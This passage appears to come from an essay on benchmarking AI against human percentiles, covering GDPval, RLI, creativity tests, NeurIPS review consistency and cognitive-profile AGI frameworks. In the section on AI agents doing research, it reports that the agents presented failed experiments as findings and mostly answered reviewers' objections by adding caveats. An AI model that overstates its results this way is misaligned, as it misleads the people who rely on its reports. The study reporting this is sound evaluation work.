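GPT-5.2 won or tied 71 percent of its GDPval comparisons at one of its highest settings, but automated only 2.5 percent of the RLI projects. GDPval's own data suggest that the gap isn't just due to clients being harder to satisfy than graders. Patwardhan and colleagues asked other experts to look again at a sample of the comparisons GPT-5 had lost. The experts rated GPT-5's work as bad or catastrophic in about 29 percent of these and better than the human's in about 23 percent. In most of the rest, they found it acceptable but not as good as the human's. GPT-5 lost at most 61 percent of its comparisons, so if the sample was typical, no more than about 18 percent of its work was unusable. Many clients would presumably have accepted the rest, yet GPT-5 automated only 1.7 percent of RLI projects.

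The kind of work probably explains much more. GDPval consists mostly of research and writing, and its answers are usually text or office documents, which language models handle well. RLI was limited to projects that evaluators could judge by looking or listening in a web browser, so it contains a lot of animation, architecture, product design and audio. It excludes server software, for example, because evaluators couldn't easily check it this way. The models' failures included corrupt files, videos of eight seconds instead of eight minutes, and houses that changed appearance from one view to the next. They did relatively well on logos, sound effects and written reports.

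RLI projects also take people about four times as long as GDPval tasks on average. In GDPval, longer tasks were harder for the models. But the Center for AI Safety found that newer models did about as well on long RLI projects as on short ones, or slightly better. Length alone is therefore a poor explanation for the gap. For example, a model can finish some digital art in minutes that would take a person hours, but fail to transcribe a short piece of music. This is also a problem for METR's time horizon, which measures a model's ability by how long its tasks take people.

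In *GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) argue that tasks in a benchmark for frontier models should not be chosen by sectors' shares of GDP. They chose areas where they expect AI to earn the most, such as chip design, biology and cybersecurity, and left out government, real estate and insurance. The best model they tested scored 12 percent. All three benchmarks cover valuable work on a computer, but their scores vary with the choice of tasks, so none of them can be read as the share of professional work that AI can do.

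### What beating the 90th percentile would take

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) uses a definition of AGI that depends on this kind of comparison. Under this definition, an AGI is a commercially available system that can outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 percent of that occupation's economically useful non-physical tasks. The system is compared with professionals' performance in 2025, and running it may cost at most five times as much as equivalent human labour.

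This standard is stricter than Expert AGI in Levels of AGI, which uses the same percentile but doesn't define how many tasks count as "most". It also specifies the reference population. A strong average can't make up for one occupation in which the system does badly.

Neither GDPval nor RLI covers enough work to test it. GDPval covers 44 of 831 listed occupations, though many of the 831 are physical. Its public tasks involve 208 of the 1,470 O\*NET tasks that Patwardhan and colleagues counted, or 14 percent. GDPval leaves out tasks that require communicating with other people, unwritten know-how or proprietary software, and it gives the system all the necessary context in advance. When the researchers cut the instructions to less than half their length, GPT-5 did worse because it struggled to work out the missing context. If a tenth of a lawyer's useful tasks involve talking to clients and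 colleagues, tests without conversation can't show that a system does more than 90 percent of the job, and the true share is surely higher than a tenth.

A tester would also need ordinary professionals from each occupation, not just impressive ones, and several pieces of work from each person, because the top tenth of a single round will include people who had a good day. The tester could then find professionals near the 90th percentile and compare the AI directly with them. An AI with the same average skill and the same variation would win half the time, whatever the value of $e$.

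Comparing it with random professionals instead would bring back the earlier problem. Under the same assumptions as before, a system exactly at the 90th percentile would win 90 percent of comparisons if $e = 0$, 77 percent if $e = s$ and 67 percent if $e = 2s$. A win rate of 75 percent could therefore be a pass or a fail, depending on $e$.

The definition applies to each task separately, so a tester would have to estimate a win rate for every task. Estimating one win rate to within 5 percentage points takes about 385 independent comparisons, so 1,470 tasks would require roughly 565,000, and an expert needs over an hour for each. A tester could save a lot of work by sampling tasks within each occupation and adding comparisons only when the result was close. The human work would also have to reflect performance in 2025. That level of performance will become harder to reconstruct as professionals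 get used to working with AI, so samples that OpenAI, the Center for AI Safety and others have already collected may become more valuable.

The cost limit is much easier to check. Patwardhan and colleagues estimate that a professional's work on a public GDPval task costs $361 on average, so the limit would be about $1,800. GPT-5's attempts cost less than a dollar. In RLI, Fable 5 had a budget of $150 per project, less than the median freelancer's price. These figures leave out the cost of checking the AI's work, but the definition counts only the cost of running the system.

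Showing that a system doesn't meet the definition takes far less data. In November 2026 the best system failed to match the freelancer on 59 percent of RLI projects. The freelancers were experienced, but it would be very surprising if nearly all of them were above the 90th percentile of their occupations. Unless the harness was badly at fault, this is good evidence that the system falls short in at least some kinds of design and animation, and falling short in one occupation is enough to fail the definition. A score near 100 percent would be harder to interpret, because if it consisted mostly of ties, it might show only that the system was as good as the freelancers.

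In the institute's survey of April and May 2026, the median expert gave an 80 percent chance that, in the judgement of most of the panel, AGI in this sense will exist before 2100. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050, and the median superforecaster, someone with an unusually good record of predictions, expects it in 2047. The forecasts are about when a majority of the panel will agree, so they can be settled without collecting half a million comparisons. But this means a very precise definition is applied through something like the opinion poll that Turing wanted to avoid.

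## Judging creative writing and research papers

Experts often disagreed about the work in GDPval, even though parts of it were either right or wrong. A short story has no such parts, and two good judges may disagree just because their tastes differ. One way to avoid this is to test a part of creativity that a computer can score.

### Ten unrelated nouns

The Divergent Association Task asks for ten nouns that are as different from each other as possible. The rules exclude names and technical terms. To score a list, a computer takes the first seven valid words and looks up an embedding for each, which is a list of numbers based on the company the word keeps in a large collection of texts. Words with related meanings have similar embeddings. If $\mathbf{w}_i$ is the embedding of the $i$-th word, the score is

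$$\frac{100}{21} \sum_{i<j} \left(1 - \cos(\mathbf{w}_i, \mathbf{w}_j)\right)$$

where the sum covers all 21 pairs of words. The cosine is close to 1 for words like "cat" and "dog", so such pairs add little. Scores usually fall between 50 and 100.

*Divergent creativity in humans and large language models* (Bellemare-Pepin, Lespinasse and colleagues, 2026) compared language models with 100,000 people from five English-speaking countries. Each model did the task 500 times. GPT-4 did best when the researchers raised its temperature, which makes a model choose unlikely words more often. It then averaged 85.6, higher than 72 percent of the people's scores. Several other models released by June 2025 also beat the human average, but none reached the average of the top half of people, which is at about the 79th percentile on a bell curve. Jay Olson, who developed the task, says in the University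 of Toronto's *AI more creative than most* that "a big chunk of people" can still outperform the models. Larger models may not close the gap quickly, since *Scaling Language Models Show Diminishing Returns in Divergent Creativity* reports that extra size helps less and less.

The 72nd percentile would make GPT-4 Competent on the scale in *Levels of AGI*, if everyone who took the test counts as a skilled adult. But Chen and Ding (2023), in *Probing the "Creativity" of Large Language Models*, found that GPT-4 outperformed 96 percent of people on the same task, which would make it Expert. They used a different setting, in which the model always picks the most likely next word.

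The percentile can also change a lot depending on which people are in the comparison group. In *The current state of artificial intelligence generative language models is more creative*, the human participants averaged 76.95 with a standard deviation of 6.13. If their scores followed a bell curve, a score of 85.6 would be at about the 92nd percentile. The 100,000 people in the larger study had heard of the task from the news, social media or friends, and people who seek out a creativity test may well be better at it than most.

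The percentile also doesn't measure how much a model repeats itself. At its default temperature, GPT-4 included "microscope" in 70 percent of its lists, while people's most common word, "car", appeared in 1.4 percent of theirs. Each list is scored separately, so a model can rank highly by giving almost the same unusual answer every time.

The score may not measure creativity at all. Nakajima, Zuiderveld and Pezzelle (2026), in *Beyond Divergent Creativity*, drew nouns at random from WordNet, a large database of English words, and scored them with a newer kind of embedding. The random lists scored higher than every family of models they tested. Drawing words at random isn't creative, so a high score isn't sufficient for creativity. This is similar to Block's argument about the Turing test, except that anyone can build a program that picks random words. Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues found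 that models score higher when asked for different words than when asked for any ten words. This shows that the models follow the instructions, but not that following them takes creativity.

The test is more useful for people, because those who score highly also tend to do well on other tests, such as thinking of unusual uses for a common object. As with the bookkeeping test, nobody can assume the same is true of a model. Other tests of this kind haven't settled the question. *Are Semantic Networks Associated with Idea Originality in Artificial Creativity?* (2026) notes that comparisons between people and language models contradict each other, probably because researchers use different methods.

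Nakajima and colleagues propose adding a cue word. The ten nouns still have to differ from each other, but each must also relate to the cue. For "unity", Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash produced "fragmentation", "harmony" and "coalition", among others. Random nouns now fail because they are irrelevant. However, the test scores novelty and appropriateness separately, and the more advanced families of models tended to gain appropriateness but lose novelty. Deciding which model is more creative therefore depends on how much weight each score gets.

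Computer scores for longer texts can conflict too. Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues compared film synopses by people and by models. The human synopses covered a wider range of meanings, but the models' wording was less repetitive.

### Expert readers and ordinary readers

In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) had readers compare human and AI writing. Writers with a Master of Fine Arts (MFA) in creative writing, as well as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, wrote passages of up to 450 words in the style of 50 celebrated authors, including Han Kang and Salman Rushdie. Readers saw a human passage and an AI passage without knowing which was which, and chose the better written one and the one closer to the author's style.

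The readers were 28 experts and 516 college-educated members of the public. The experts were the MFA writers themselves, though none judged their own passages. In the first round, the models worked from the same instructions as the writers. The researchers then fine-tuned ChatGPT, training it further on the complete works of each of 30 authors.

The paper reports odds ratios, which are easy to misread. If the AI wins a share $p$ of comparisons, the odds of choosing its passage are $p/(1-p)$ and the odds of choosing the human's are $(1-p)/p$. Dividing the first by the second gives

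$$\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^2$$

so the experts' odds ratio of 0.13 for the quality of the prompted models' writing corresponds to a win rate of about 27 percent. The table converts the other ratios in the same way, and the results for the fine-tuned model match the win rates in the paper.

| AI's win rate | Experts, style | Experts, quality | Public, style | Public, quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
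| Prompted models | 29% | 27% | 51% | 57% |
| Fine-tuned ChatGPT | 74% | 58% | 80% | 70% |

A system's tier depends on who judges it. Under the simple assumptions used earlier for GDPval, a win rate below 50 percent puts a system below the median writer in the comparison. The prompted models would miss the Competent tier for quality if experts judged them, but reach it if the public did. After fine-tuning, both groups preferred the AI's writing, but they could still place it in different tiers. If individual pieces of work vary twice as much as writers' average skill, a win rate of 58 percent corresponds to about the 73rd percentile and one of 70 percent to about the 94th, which would put the same system in the Competent tier by the experts' judgments and the Expert tier by the public's.

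The experts agreed with each other more than the public did, which is one reason to trust them more. The usual measure of agreement is kappa, which is 0 when judges agree only as often as they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. For the quality of the prompted models' writing, kappa was 0.41 among experts and 0.08 among the public. At 0.08, two readers pick the same passage only about 55 percent of the time. But most novels are for the public, and low agreement may just mean that people have different tastes.

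The experts may also have been reacting to signs that a machine wrote the passage. A detection program recognised 97 percent of the prompted passages as AI writing, but only 3 percent of the fine-tuned ones. Before fine-tuning, the more detectable a passage was as AI writing, the less the experts liked it, though the public didn't mind. Features such as clichés account for about 16 percent of the effect on the experts. An expert who marks a passage down for being AI, rather than for its clichés, isn't judging the writing. Fine-tuning both reduced the clichés and made the passages harder to recognise, so either change could explain why the experts changed their minds.

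In a related experiment, *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026) interviewed writers who had discovered that they preferred the AI's work. Many of them now valued writing more for the process and intention behind it and less for the quality of the text. This replaces a capability-based standard with a process-based one. They may be right that people value a poem partly because somebody meant it, but an AI system could never meet that standard by writing better prose.

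### One paper, two committees

Scientists may agree more about research papers than readers do about creative writing, since a proof can be wrong and an experiment can be too small. NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, has twice tested how well its reviewers agree by sending about a tenth of its submissions to two separate committees.

*Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) reports that two committees reviewing the same 166 submissions to the 2014 NeurIPS conference disagreed about whether to accept 43 of them, or 26 percent. This figure understates how much the list of accepted papers depended on the committee, because both committees rejected most submissions. One committee accepted 43 papers and the other 44, but only 22 were on both lists, so about half of the accepted papers would have been different with other reviewers.

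*Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) describes a larger experiment from 2021, in which the committees disagreed about 23 percent of 882 papers. The researchers also worked out what would have happened if the conference had been more or less selective.

| Share of papers accepted | Accepted papers that the other committee would reject | The same if both chose at random |
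|---|---|---|
| 34.4% | 42.7% | 65.6% |
| 22.7% (actual) | 50.6% | 77.3% |
| 16.0% | 63.2% | 84.0% |
| 3.1% | 88.8% | 96.9% |

A "top 10 percent" label would fall between the last two rows. At least 60 percent of the papers in one committee's top 10 percent would probably be missing from the other's. The two committees' average final scores had a correlation of 0.59, which implies a similar figure, about 62 percent, if the scores follow a bell curve.

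Much of this disagreement was mild. When the organisers asked senior reviewers about papers on which the committees had split, 48 percent of the responses described the paper as borderline. The committees' top 3 percent is also a special case, because they chose those papers for prominent slots partly for their broad interest. Still, committees disagree too often for one committee's rating of one paper to establish that an AI system writes papers at the 90th percentile.

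It also leaves room for selective reporting. In 2021 a paper that one committee rejected had a 14.9 percent chance of acceptance by the other. If a developer submits ten such papers, and their chances are independent, the probability that at least one gets in is

$$1 - 0.851^{10} \approx 0.80$$

so a single accepted paper means little unless we know how many others the developer submitted.

Averaging over more reviewers would make the ranking steadier, with diminishing returns, but it isn't clear what the steadier ranking would measure. Cortes and Lawrence estimate that, after adjusting for how harsh each reviewer is, about half of the variation in scores comes from opinions that other reviewers don't share. They also looked up the 2014 papers' citations seven years later. Citations had essentially no correlation with reviewers' scores among accepted papers, and a correlation of 0.22 among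 rejected ones. One rejected paper had more citations than all but two of the accepted papers.

Citations measure quality imperfectly, and a correlation between citations and review scores is harder to find among accepted papers because their scores are all fairly high. But Cortes and Lawrence conclude that the reviewers were better at identifying bad papers than good ones. If so, percentiles of research quality are least reliable near the top, where the Expert and Exceptional tiers begin.

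### Grading papers by AI agents

The lower end may be easier. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the main questions from two unpublished NeurIPS submissions. One was about the personas language models adopt, and the other was about detecting changes in the data given to a model. Each agent had six days, $3,000 for its own running costs, and extra computing power for experiments. One author from each original paper then graded the agent's paper as if reviewing it for NeurIPS.

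Both papers failed clearly, scoring 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents did all the engineering without help, including large literature reviews and hundreds of experiments, but their judgement was much worse. They tried ambitious ideas first, dropped them after small tests on hand-picked or artificial data, and presented the failures as findings. One reviewer called the step from a few failed attempts to a general impossibility "a huge leap". AI reviewers kept rejecting the drafts, often for the same reasons the human reviewers later gave, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. Both finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent.

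The graders knew the question far better than an ordinary reviewer would, but they also knew that an AI had written the paper and might have preferred their own approach. Two papers are too few to show how often agents fail. Kirgis and colleagues reran one question with GPT-5.6 Sol and found much the same problems, but they had not yet tested newer or stronger models. They disclose that some of them were already sceptical of imminent runaway progress in AI.

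These limits seem unlikely to have changed the verdict. Both papers also broke the conference's page limit, which would have led to rejection without review, and anyone can read the reviewers' objections. "Not good enough to publish" is a criterion-referenced judgement, and reviewers can agree on it even when they can't agree on which of two good papers is better.

### When each work is better at something

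NeurIPS asks reviewers to consider quality, clarity, originality and significance. Cortes and Lawrence suspect that reviewers disagree partly because they weight these criteria differently. Two reviewers could then agree on every strength and weakness of two papers and still rank them in opposite orders.

Suppose a program writes a client a letter that gets 9 out of 10 for accuracy and 5 for clarity. A human adviser's letter gets 6 for accuracy and 9 for clarity. If accuracy has weight $w$ and clarity has the rest, the program's letter scores higher when

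$$9w + 5(1 - w) > 6w + 9(1 - w)$$

which means that $w$ is more than 4/7, or about 0.57. With a weight of 0.7 on accuracy, the program wins by 7.8 to 6.9. With equal weights, it loses by 7 to 7.5.

Suppose that 90 of 100 advisers write letters like the human one, and that the other ten beat the program on both counts. The program is then at the 90th percentile with the first weighting, which counts as Expert, but beats nobody with the second. The right weighting depends on what the client needs, so further study of the letters wouldn't settle it.

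The grades in Kirgis and colleagues' study have the same structure. Out of 4, the paper on personas got 2 for quality, 1 for clarity, 2 for significance and 3 for originality. The other paper got 1, 2, 2 and 2 in the same order. If we treat the two graders' marks as comparable, the first paper scores higher with equal weights, by 8 to 7. But the second scores higher if clarity counts for more than 40 percent and the other three criteria share the rest equally.

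As with lists of tasks, the weights don't affect which of two works ranks higher if one is at least as good as the other on every criterion. This becomes rarer as criteria are added. If the criteria are unrelated and there are no ties, one work is better on every criterion in half of all pairs when there are two criteria, but in only an eighth when there are four. Real criteria are usually related, since careful researchers often write clearly too, so one work is better on every criterion somewhat more often than these figures suggest.

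Judges' votes don't necessarily produce a ranking. Suppose three judges read three stories, and one cares only about plot, one only about style and one only about character. On those qualities, in that order, story A scores 3, 2 and 1 out of 3, B scores 2, 1 and 3, and C scores 1, 3 and 2. Two of the three judges prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A, so the votes give no order from which to calculate a percentile.

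Cortes and Lawrence suggest that reviewers score each criterion separately and that the programme committee agree on how to combine the scores. Official graders of bar-examination essays do something similar when they practise with a common guide. This should make rankings more consistent, and is fairer to the people being ranked. But the resulting percentile is only as meaningful as the weights given to the criteria, so anyone who reports the percentile should also report the weights.

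### Judging the judges

Choosing better judges could help as well, but there is usually no answer key for finding out who they are. Weiss and Shanteau (2003), in *Empirical assessment of expertise*, propose a way to do without one. They argue that an expert must be able to tell different cases apart and must treat similar cases alike. Their index combines the two:

$$\text{CWS} = \frac{\text{discrimination}}{\text{inconsistency}}$$

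The letters stand for Cochran, Weiss and Shanteau. One simple way to measure both parts is to have a judge mark the same essays twice, far enough apart that the judge forgets the first marks. Discrimination is then the variance of the essays' average marks, and inconsistency is the variance between an essay's two marks, averaged over all the essays.

Suppose a judge scores three essays twice each, giving the first 9 and 8, the second 6 and 5, and the third 3 and 2. The averages are 8.5, 5.5 and 2.5, which have a variance of 9. The variance within each pair is 0.5, so the index is 9 / 0.5 = 18. Another judge gives the same essays 8 and 4, 4 and 6, and 5 and 3. The averages are 6, 5 and 4, which have a variance of 1, and the variance within pairs averages 4, so the index is 1 / 4 = 0.25. The index uses both variances because a judge who gives every essay a 5 is perfectly consistent but doesn't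 distinguish between essays.

Having judges rate the same work twice could clarify some of the disagreements above. The NeurIPS experiments compared different reviewers, so they can't show whether each reviewer would give the same paper the same score again. The low agreement among ordinary readers also doesn't show whether each reader would choose the same passages again. Readers who did would seem to differ from others in taste, while those whose choices changed would seem more likely to be guessing. A benchmark could drop judges who guess and report separate results for groups whose tastes differ.

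The index's main weakness is that it can be high for a judge who is consistently wrong. A judge who marked essays by their length would discriminate between them perfectly and give the same essay the same mark every time, so the index would be as high as possible. Cortes and Lawrence likewise write that "Consistency does not imply correctness," and give the example of committees that would always agree because they accept the papers with the most references.

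This matters particularly for AI judges, which can be very consistent. In a preliminary comparison by Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues, GPT-4 rated creative texts more consistently than human experts did, but its ratings agreed with the experts' ratings less than the experts agreed with each other. A high index would be compatible with GPT-4 being the better judge, or with it consistently giving high ratings for something that readers don't value.

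## Cognitive profiles scored against human samples

Judges disagree about stories and research papers partly because each piece of work draws on many abilities at once. Psychologists usually measure people's mental abilities one at a time, using short tasks with right answers, such as repeating a list of digits in reverse. Two recent proposals take a similar approach to AI systems, each replacing the open list of tasks with ten broad abilities.

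### A score out of 100

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines an AGI as an AI that can at least match the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". Its ten abilities come from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which models human intelligence as a hierarchy, with general intelligence at the top, broad abilities such as visual processing below it, and narrow abilities such as finding a path through a maze below those. Psychologists arrived at this structure by giving people many tests and finding which scores tend to rise and fall together.

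Each broad ability is worth 10 points, and a system needs all 100 to count as an AGI.

| Ability | Example of a task | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | say what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | find the typos in a document | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | solve a word problem | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | find the rule behind a pattern | 0 | 7 |
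| Working memory | make several changes to a short list | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | recall a story from two days ago | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | list uses for a pencil in one minute | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | say which flat pattern folds into a given cube | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | write down what a speaker says | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | copy a passage quickly | 3 | 3 |
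| Total | | 27 | 57 |

Hendrycks and colleagues scored a text-only version of GPT-4. At least 28 of the 73 points it missed were for tasks with images or sound. GPT-5 scored 30 points higher than GPT-4, gaining 12 points on those tasks and 13 on reasoning and mathematics.

Both models scored zero on storing new memories. In these tests, the tester gives the system something new to learn, such as a limerick, the plot of a story or a user's preference for the Oxford comma. After the equivalent of two days or a week of other experience, the tester opens a new session and checks whether the system still knows it.

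Many of the points are all or nothing. For example, a system gets four points for not making things up only if its rate of invented answers on a set of factual questions is below 5 percent. Models with rates of 6 percent and 60 percent both get zero. Improving from 6 percent to 4 percent would raise a model's total by four points, as much as GPT-5's whole score for visual processing.

The pass marks also compare systems with people in different ways. For finding rules in patterns, a system gets half marks at the 50th percentile of a human population and full marks at the 90th. For science, it needs the top grade on Advanced Placement exams, which American school students take for college credit, in at least two of physics, chemistry and biology. That grade often corresponds to about the 80th percentile of candidates or better. For listing uses for a pencil, the system only has to match a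 typical well-educated adult, and for common sense it has to reach fixed levels of accuracy on two benchmarks. A score of 57 therefore mostly measures performance against set standards, some of which are ranks among people, and is not itself a percentile or a share of human intelligence.

A well-educated adult would be very unlikely to score 100. By definition, nine out of ten people are below the 90th percentile on the pattern test, and few graduates could still get top grades in two sciences, two social sciences and two kinds of history. One point requires generating a short video, for example of a grizzly bear catching a fish, which no person can do without tools. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that a score of 100 represents a "highly proficient" person who has mastered everything on the test, not someone who merely has a degree. A system could therefore match most well-educated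 adults and still be well short of AGI on this scale. Measuring the gap would require giving such adults the whole test.

Hendrycks and colleagues' website for the definition gives only these two scores. GPT-5 got no points for adapting to rules that change without warning, an ability the paper relates to ARC-AGI-3. Models have improved a lot on that benchmark since then, so 57 is probably a poor estimate of how the best current systems would score.

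### Weights and workarounds

Hendrycks and colleagues give each ability a tenth of the points to stay neutral about which abilities matter most, though they accept that other weights could be reasonable. One argument for giving on-the-spot reasoning more weight is that it strongly predicts how people perform on other mental tests. They respond that it may not predict the same things in an AI system.

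GPT-5's total depends on how the ten abilities are weighted. It scored 29 of the 30 points for knowledge, language and mathematics, but only 28 of the 70 points for everything else. Its total would be 68 percent if those three abilities made up half of the score, and 51 percent if they made up a fifth. But no weighting would put GPT-5 below GPT-4, because GPT-5 did at least as well on all ten abilities.

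Adding the scores may be a bigger problem than weighting them. Hendrycks and colleagues compare a mind to an engine whose power depends on its weakest part, and they warn that a system with 90 points but no long-term storage would have a form of amnesia. But when the scores are added, strong abilities make up for weak ones. Multiplying the ten scores would avoid this, but GPT-5 would then get zero, which is clearly too harsh for a system that can do so much. The researchers recommend publishing the whole profile instead of just the total, which seems right even though a single figure such as 57 percent is much easier to repeat.

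Hendrycks and colleagues also consider how a system earns its points. Current systems often make up for poor long-term storage by keeping a very long record in working memory, and for unreliable recall by searching the web. The paper calls these workarounds "capability contortions". External tools are turned off in the tests of storage and invented answers, so the test is partly process-based. A program that looks up every date might answer history questions as accurately as a historian, but it would get no credit for remembering the dates.

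Their reasons for this are mostly about results, though. Very long records are expensive and tend to fail on work that lasts for weeks, and a web search can't retrieve what a client asked for yesterday. Someone who prefers capability tests could accept these reasons but conclude that the system should be given a three-week job with its usual tools, and get full credit if it succeeds.

### DeepMind's ten faculties

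*Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, the framework that Ryan Burnell and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in March 2026, allows more workarounds. They think existing AGI benchmarks, including the one by Hendrycks and colleagues, miss parts of human cognition and lack robust comparisons with people.

Eight of the ten faculties that Burnell and colleagues list are basic: perception, generation (producing text, speech or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowing and monitoring one's own thinking) and executive functions, such as planning and resisting habits. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of these. Knowledge is only a part of memory, so a system gains less from training on a lot of text. They leave out speed because it depends partly on hardware and network connections, but they want testers to measure it separately.

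They also leave out creativity as a faculty because judgements of creative quality are so subjective. They suggest instead testing abilities that contribute to it, such as switching between ways of thinking. This avoids ranking short stories, but the same problem arises in other faculties, such as social cognition, which includes negotiation. A tester could rank negotiators by the price they get, but some might get a slightly worse price and keep the other side's goodwill.

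In this framework, testers first give the system many tasks for each of ten faculties, in varied formats, using private questions that an independent party has checked. A large sample of people then does the same tasks with the same instructions and tools. Finally, the testers calculate the percentage of people the system outperforms on each faculty. This produces a profile of ten percentiles, with no overall score. The paper illustrates the method with three hypothetical systems.

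Burnell and colleagues focus on what a system can accomplish rather than how it does so, and apply this principle further than Hendrycks and colleagues do. For example, they don't divide memory into short-term and long-term mechanisms, because that division describes the human brain and may not fit a machine. If a system keeps track of a client's wishes for a month, it makes no difference whether it changed its own parameters or reread a long record.

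They also want to test the whole system, including its built-in tools, since outsiders often can't separate the model from the rest. They acknowledge that if a system can search the internet during a test of historical knowledge, the test measures how well it searches instead of what it remembers. Giving people a search engine too makes the comparison fair, but the test still doesn't measure memory.

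The framework's appendix excludes automatic pattern matching, in most cases, from what counts as reasoning. This doesn't fit the principle, because it is a condition on the process, and a system that reached every correct conclusion by matching patterns would fail it. In practice, varied private questions should reveal whether a system's patterns generalise, and if they work on every new question, the system will get a high percentile despite the exclusion.

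The categories come from research on people, which affects what testers look for. People need attention because they can't examine everything at once. A bookkeeping program that processes every line of a ledger equally doesn't need to choose what to examine, but it could still do well on an attention test that only measures whether irrelevant entries reduce its accuracy. The more serious risk is that testers will miss abilities that people lack. Morris, Altman and colleagues raise this concern about cognitive frameworks in general. They add that researchers haven't yet shown that cognitive tests predict what an AI system can do in practical work. Burnell and colleagues agree that this needs more research, and they don't want their tests to replace trials of a system in the job it will do.

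### From skilled adults to educated adults

Levels of AGI compares a system with skilled adults, while the new framework uses a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. The change makes little difference for abilities that nearly every adult has, such as understanding speech, but it can make a large difference for the specialised ones the new framework includes, such as writing code and knowledge of law and medicine.

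Suppose that 5 percent of the sample can program and that everyone else would do worse on a programming test than any of them. By the formula used earlier for bookkeepers, a system that matches the median programmer is at

$$0.95 + 0.05 \times 0.50 = 0.975$$

or between the 97th and 98th percentiles of the sample. It would be only Competent in Levels of AGI. Even a system at the 99th percentile of the sample would beat just 80 percent of programmers, so it would still be below Expert. A high percentile in the new framework is therefore much weaker evidence that a system could replace a specialist. On the other hand, testers no longer have to decide who counts as skilled, which was especially difficult for things like giving advice.

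Each percentile also summarises a whole faculty, so the problem of choosing weights arises within faculties too. Memory includes general knowledge and the ability to remember particular events. A system might score three standard deviations above the human average on knowledge and two below it on remembering events. If the two count equally, its average is half a standard deviation above the human one, so it would probably be above the median for memory despite its poor memory for events. Burnell and colleagues discuss simple averages and more sophisticated statistical models for combining scores, but don't settle on one. Hendrycks and colleagues score memory storage separately, so their profile would clearly show the weakness.

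Researchers have to write the tests before anyone can produce these profiles. In March 2026 Google announced a competition to write them, in the post that introduced *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*. The competition was held on Kaggle, a website for data-science contests, and had five tracks, for the faculties where Google thought good tests were most lacking: learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition. The prizes totaled $200,000, with $10,000 for each of the top two entries in every track and $25,000 for each of the four best overall. Entries closed on 16 April, and Google planned to announce the results on 1 June.

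Entrants could try their tests on a selection of leading models. This can show whether a test separates strong models from weak ones, but converting the scores into human percentiles requires a human sample.

### Above the median on everything

Burnell and colleagues write that a system above the median on all ten faculties would show that it can match the cognitive capabilities of "at least 50% of the human sample". This is true of each faculty separately, but the half may be made up of different people each time, so the system may match fewer than half of the people on all ten.

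The calculation below isn't in their paper. Suppose a system is exactly at the median on every faculty, and that a person's score on one faculty tells us nothing about that person's score on another. The chance that a randomly chosen person is below the median on all ten is then

$$\left(\frac{1}{2}\right)^{10} = \frac{1}{1024}$$

so the system would outperform only about one person in a thousand on everything.

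Real abilities aren't independent, since people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. Suppose instead that scores follow a bell curve and that each pair of faculties has a correlation of 0.5. We can model this by making each score the sum of two equally variable parts: a general part $g$, which is the same for all of a person's faculties, and a specific part $s_i$ for each one. The average of each part is zero. A person is below the median on all ten faculties if $g + s_i < 0$ every time, which means that $-g$ is larger than all ten of the specific parts. These eleven numbers are independent and follow the same bell curve, so each is equally likely to be the largest. The chance that it is $-g$ is

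$$\frac{1}{11}$$

or about 9 percent. This is far more than one in a thousand, but still far less than half.

To outperform half of the people in the sample on all ten faculties at once, a system would have to score at about the 93rd percentile on each faculty if people's scores on the ten were independent, or about the 86th if each pair of scores had a correlation of 0.5.

A more favourable reading of the claim compares people by the average of their ten scores. If the scores follow a bell curve, a system at the median on every faculty has the same average as the median person. It can be ahead of half the sample overall even though most of those people beat it on at least one faculty. "Matching" half of the sample could mean matching their average scores or matching them on every faculty, so a tester should say which.

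By symmetry, a person has the same small chance of being above the median on all ten faculties. Burnell and colleagues say that a system below the median on one or more faculties has "significant cognitive weaknesses". By this standard, about 91 percent of people would have such weaknesses if the correlation between faculties were 0.5, and almost everyone would if the faculties were independent. Being slightly worse than average at something is normal and doesn't usually prevent a person from doing a job. The profile would be more informative if it distinguished a system at the 45th percentile from one at the 2nd.

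Requiring ten separate successes also makes measurement errors matter more. Suppose a system is slightly above the median in all ten faculties, but each test has an independent 10 percent chance of placing it below. It would score above the median on all ten tests only about 35 percent of the time.

Their claim about the 99th percentile holds up much better. They write that a system at that level on all ten faculties can match almost anyone in the sample on every faculty. On each faculty, at most 1 percent of people outperform such a system, so at most 10 percent outperform it on at least one of the ten, however scores on the faculties are correlated.

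If the same people took all the tests, a tester could count how many of them the system beats on every test, and wouldn't have to guess the correlations. Using different people for each faculty would be easier to organise, and the ten percentiles would look the same, but this count would be impossible.

### Test ceilings and the jaggedness index

A test can also be too easy to support a high percentile. Morris, Altman and colleagues limit each of their standardised scores to a range from $-C$ to $C$, with $C = 3$ in their example, so that one extraordinary ability doesn't swamp the rest. If $x$ is the model's score, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the human average and standard deviation, then

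$$z = \max\left(-C,\ \min\left(C,\ \frac{x - \mu}{\sigma}\right)\right)$$

Their mathematics test, the 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), has 15 questions worth one point each. With $\mu = 6.24$ and $\sigma = 3.5$, as before, Gemini 3 Pro's score of 14.25 gives a $z$ of 2.29, which is at about the 98.9th percentile on a bell curve. A perfect paper gives

$$\frac{15 - 6.24}{3.5} \approx 2.50$$

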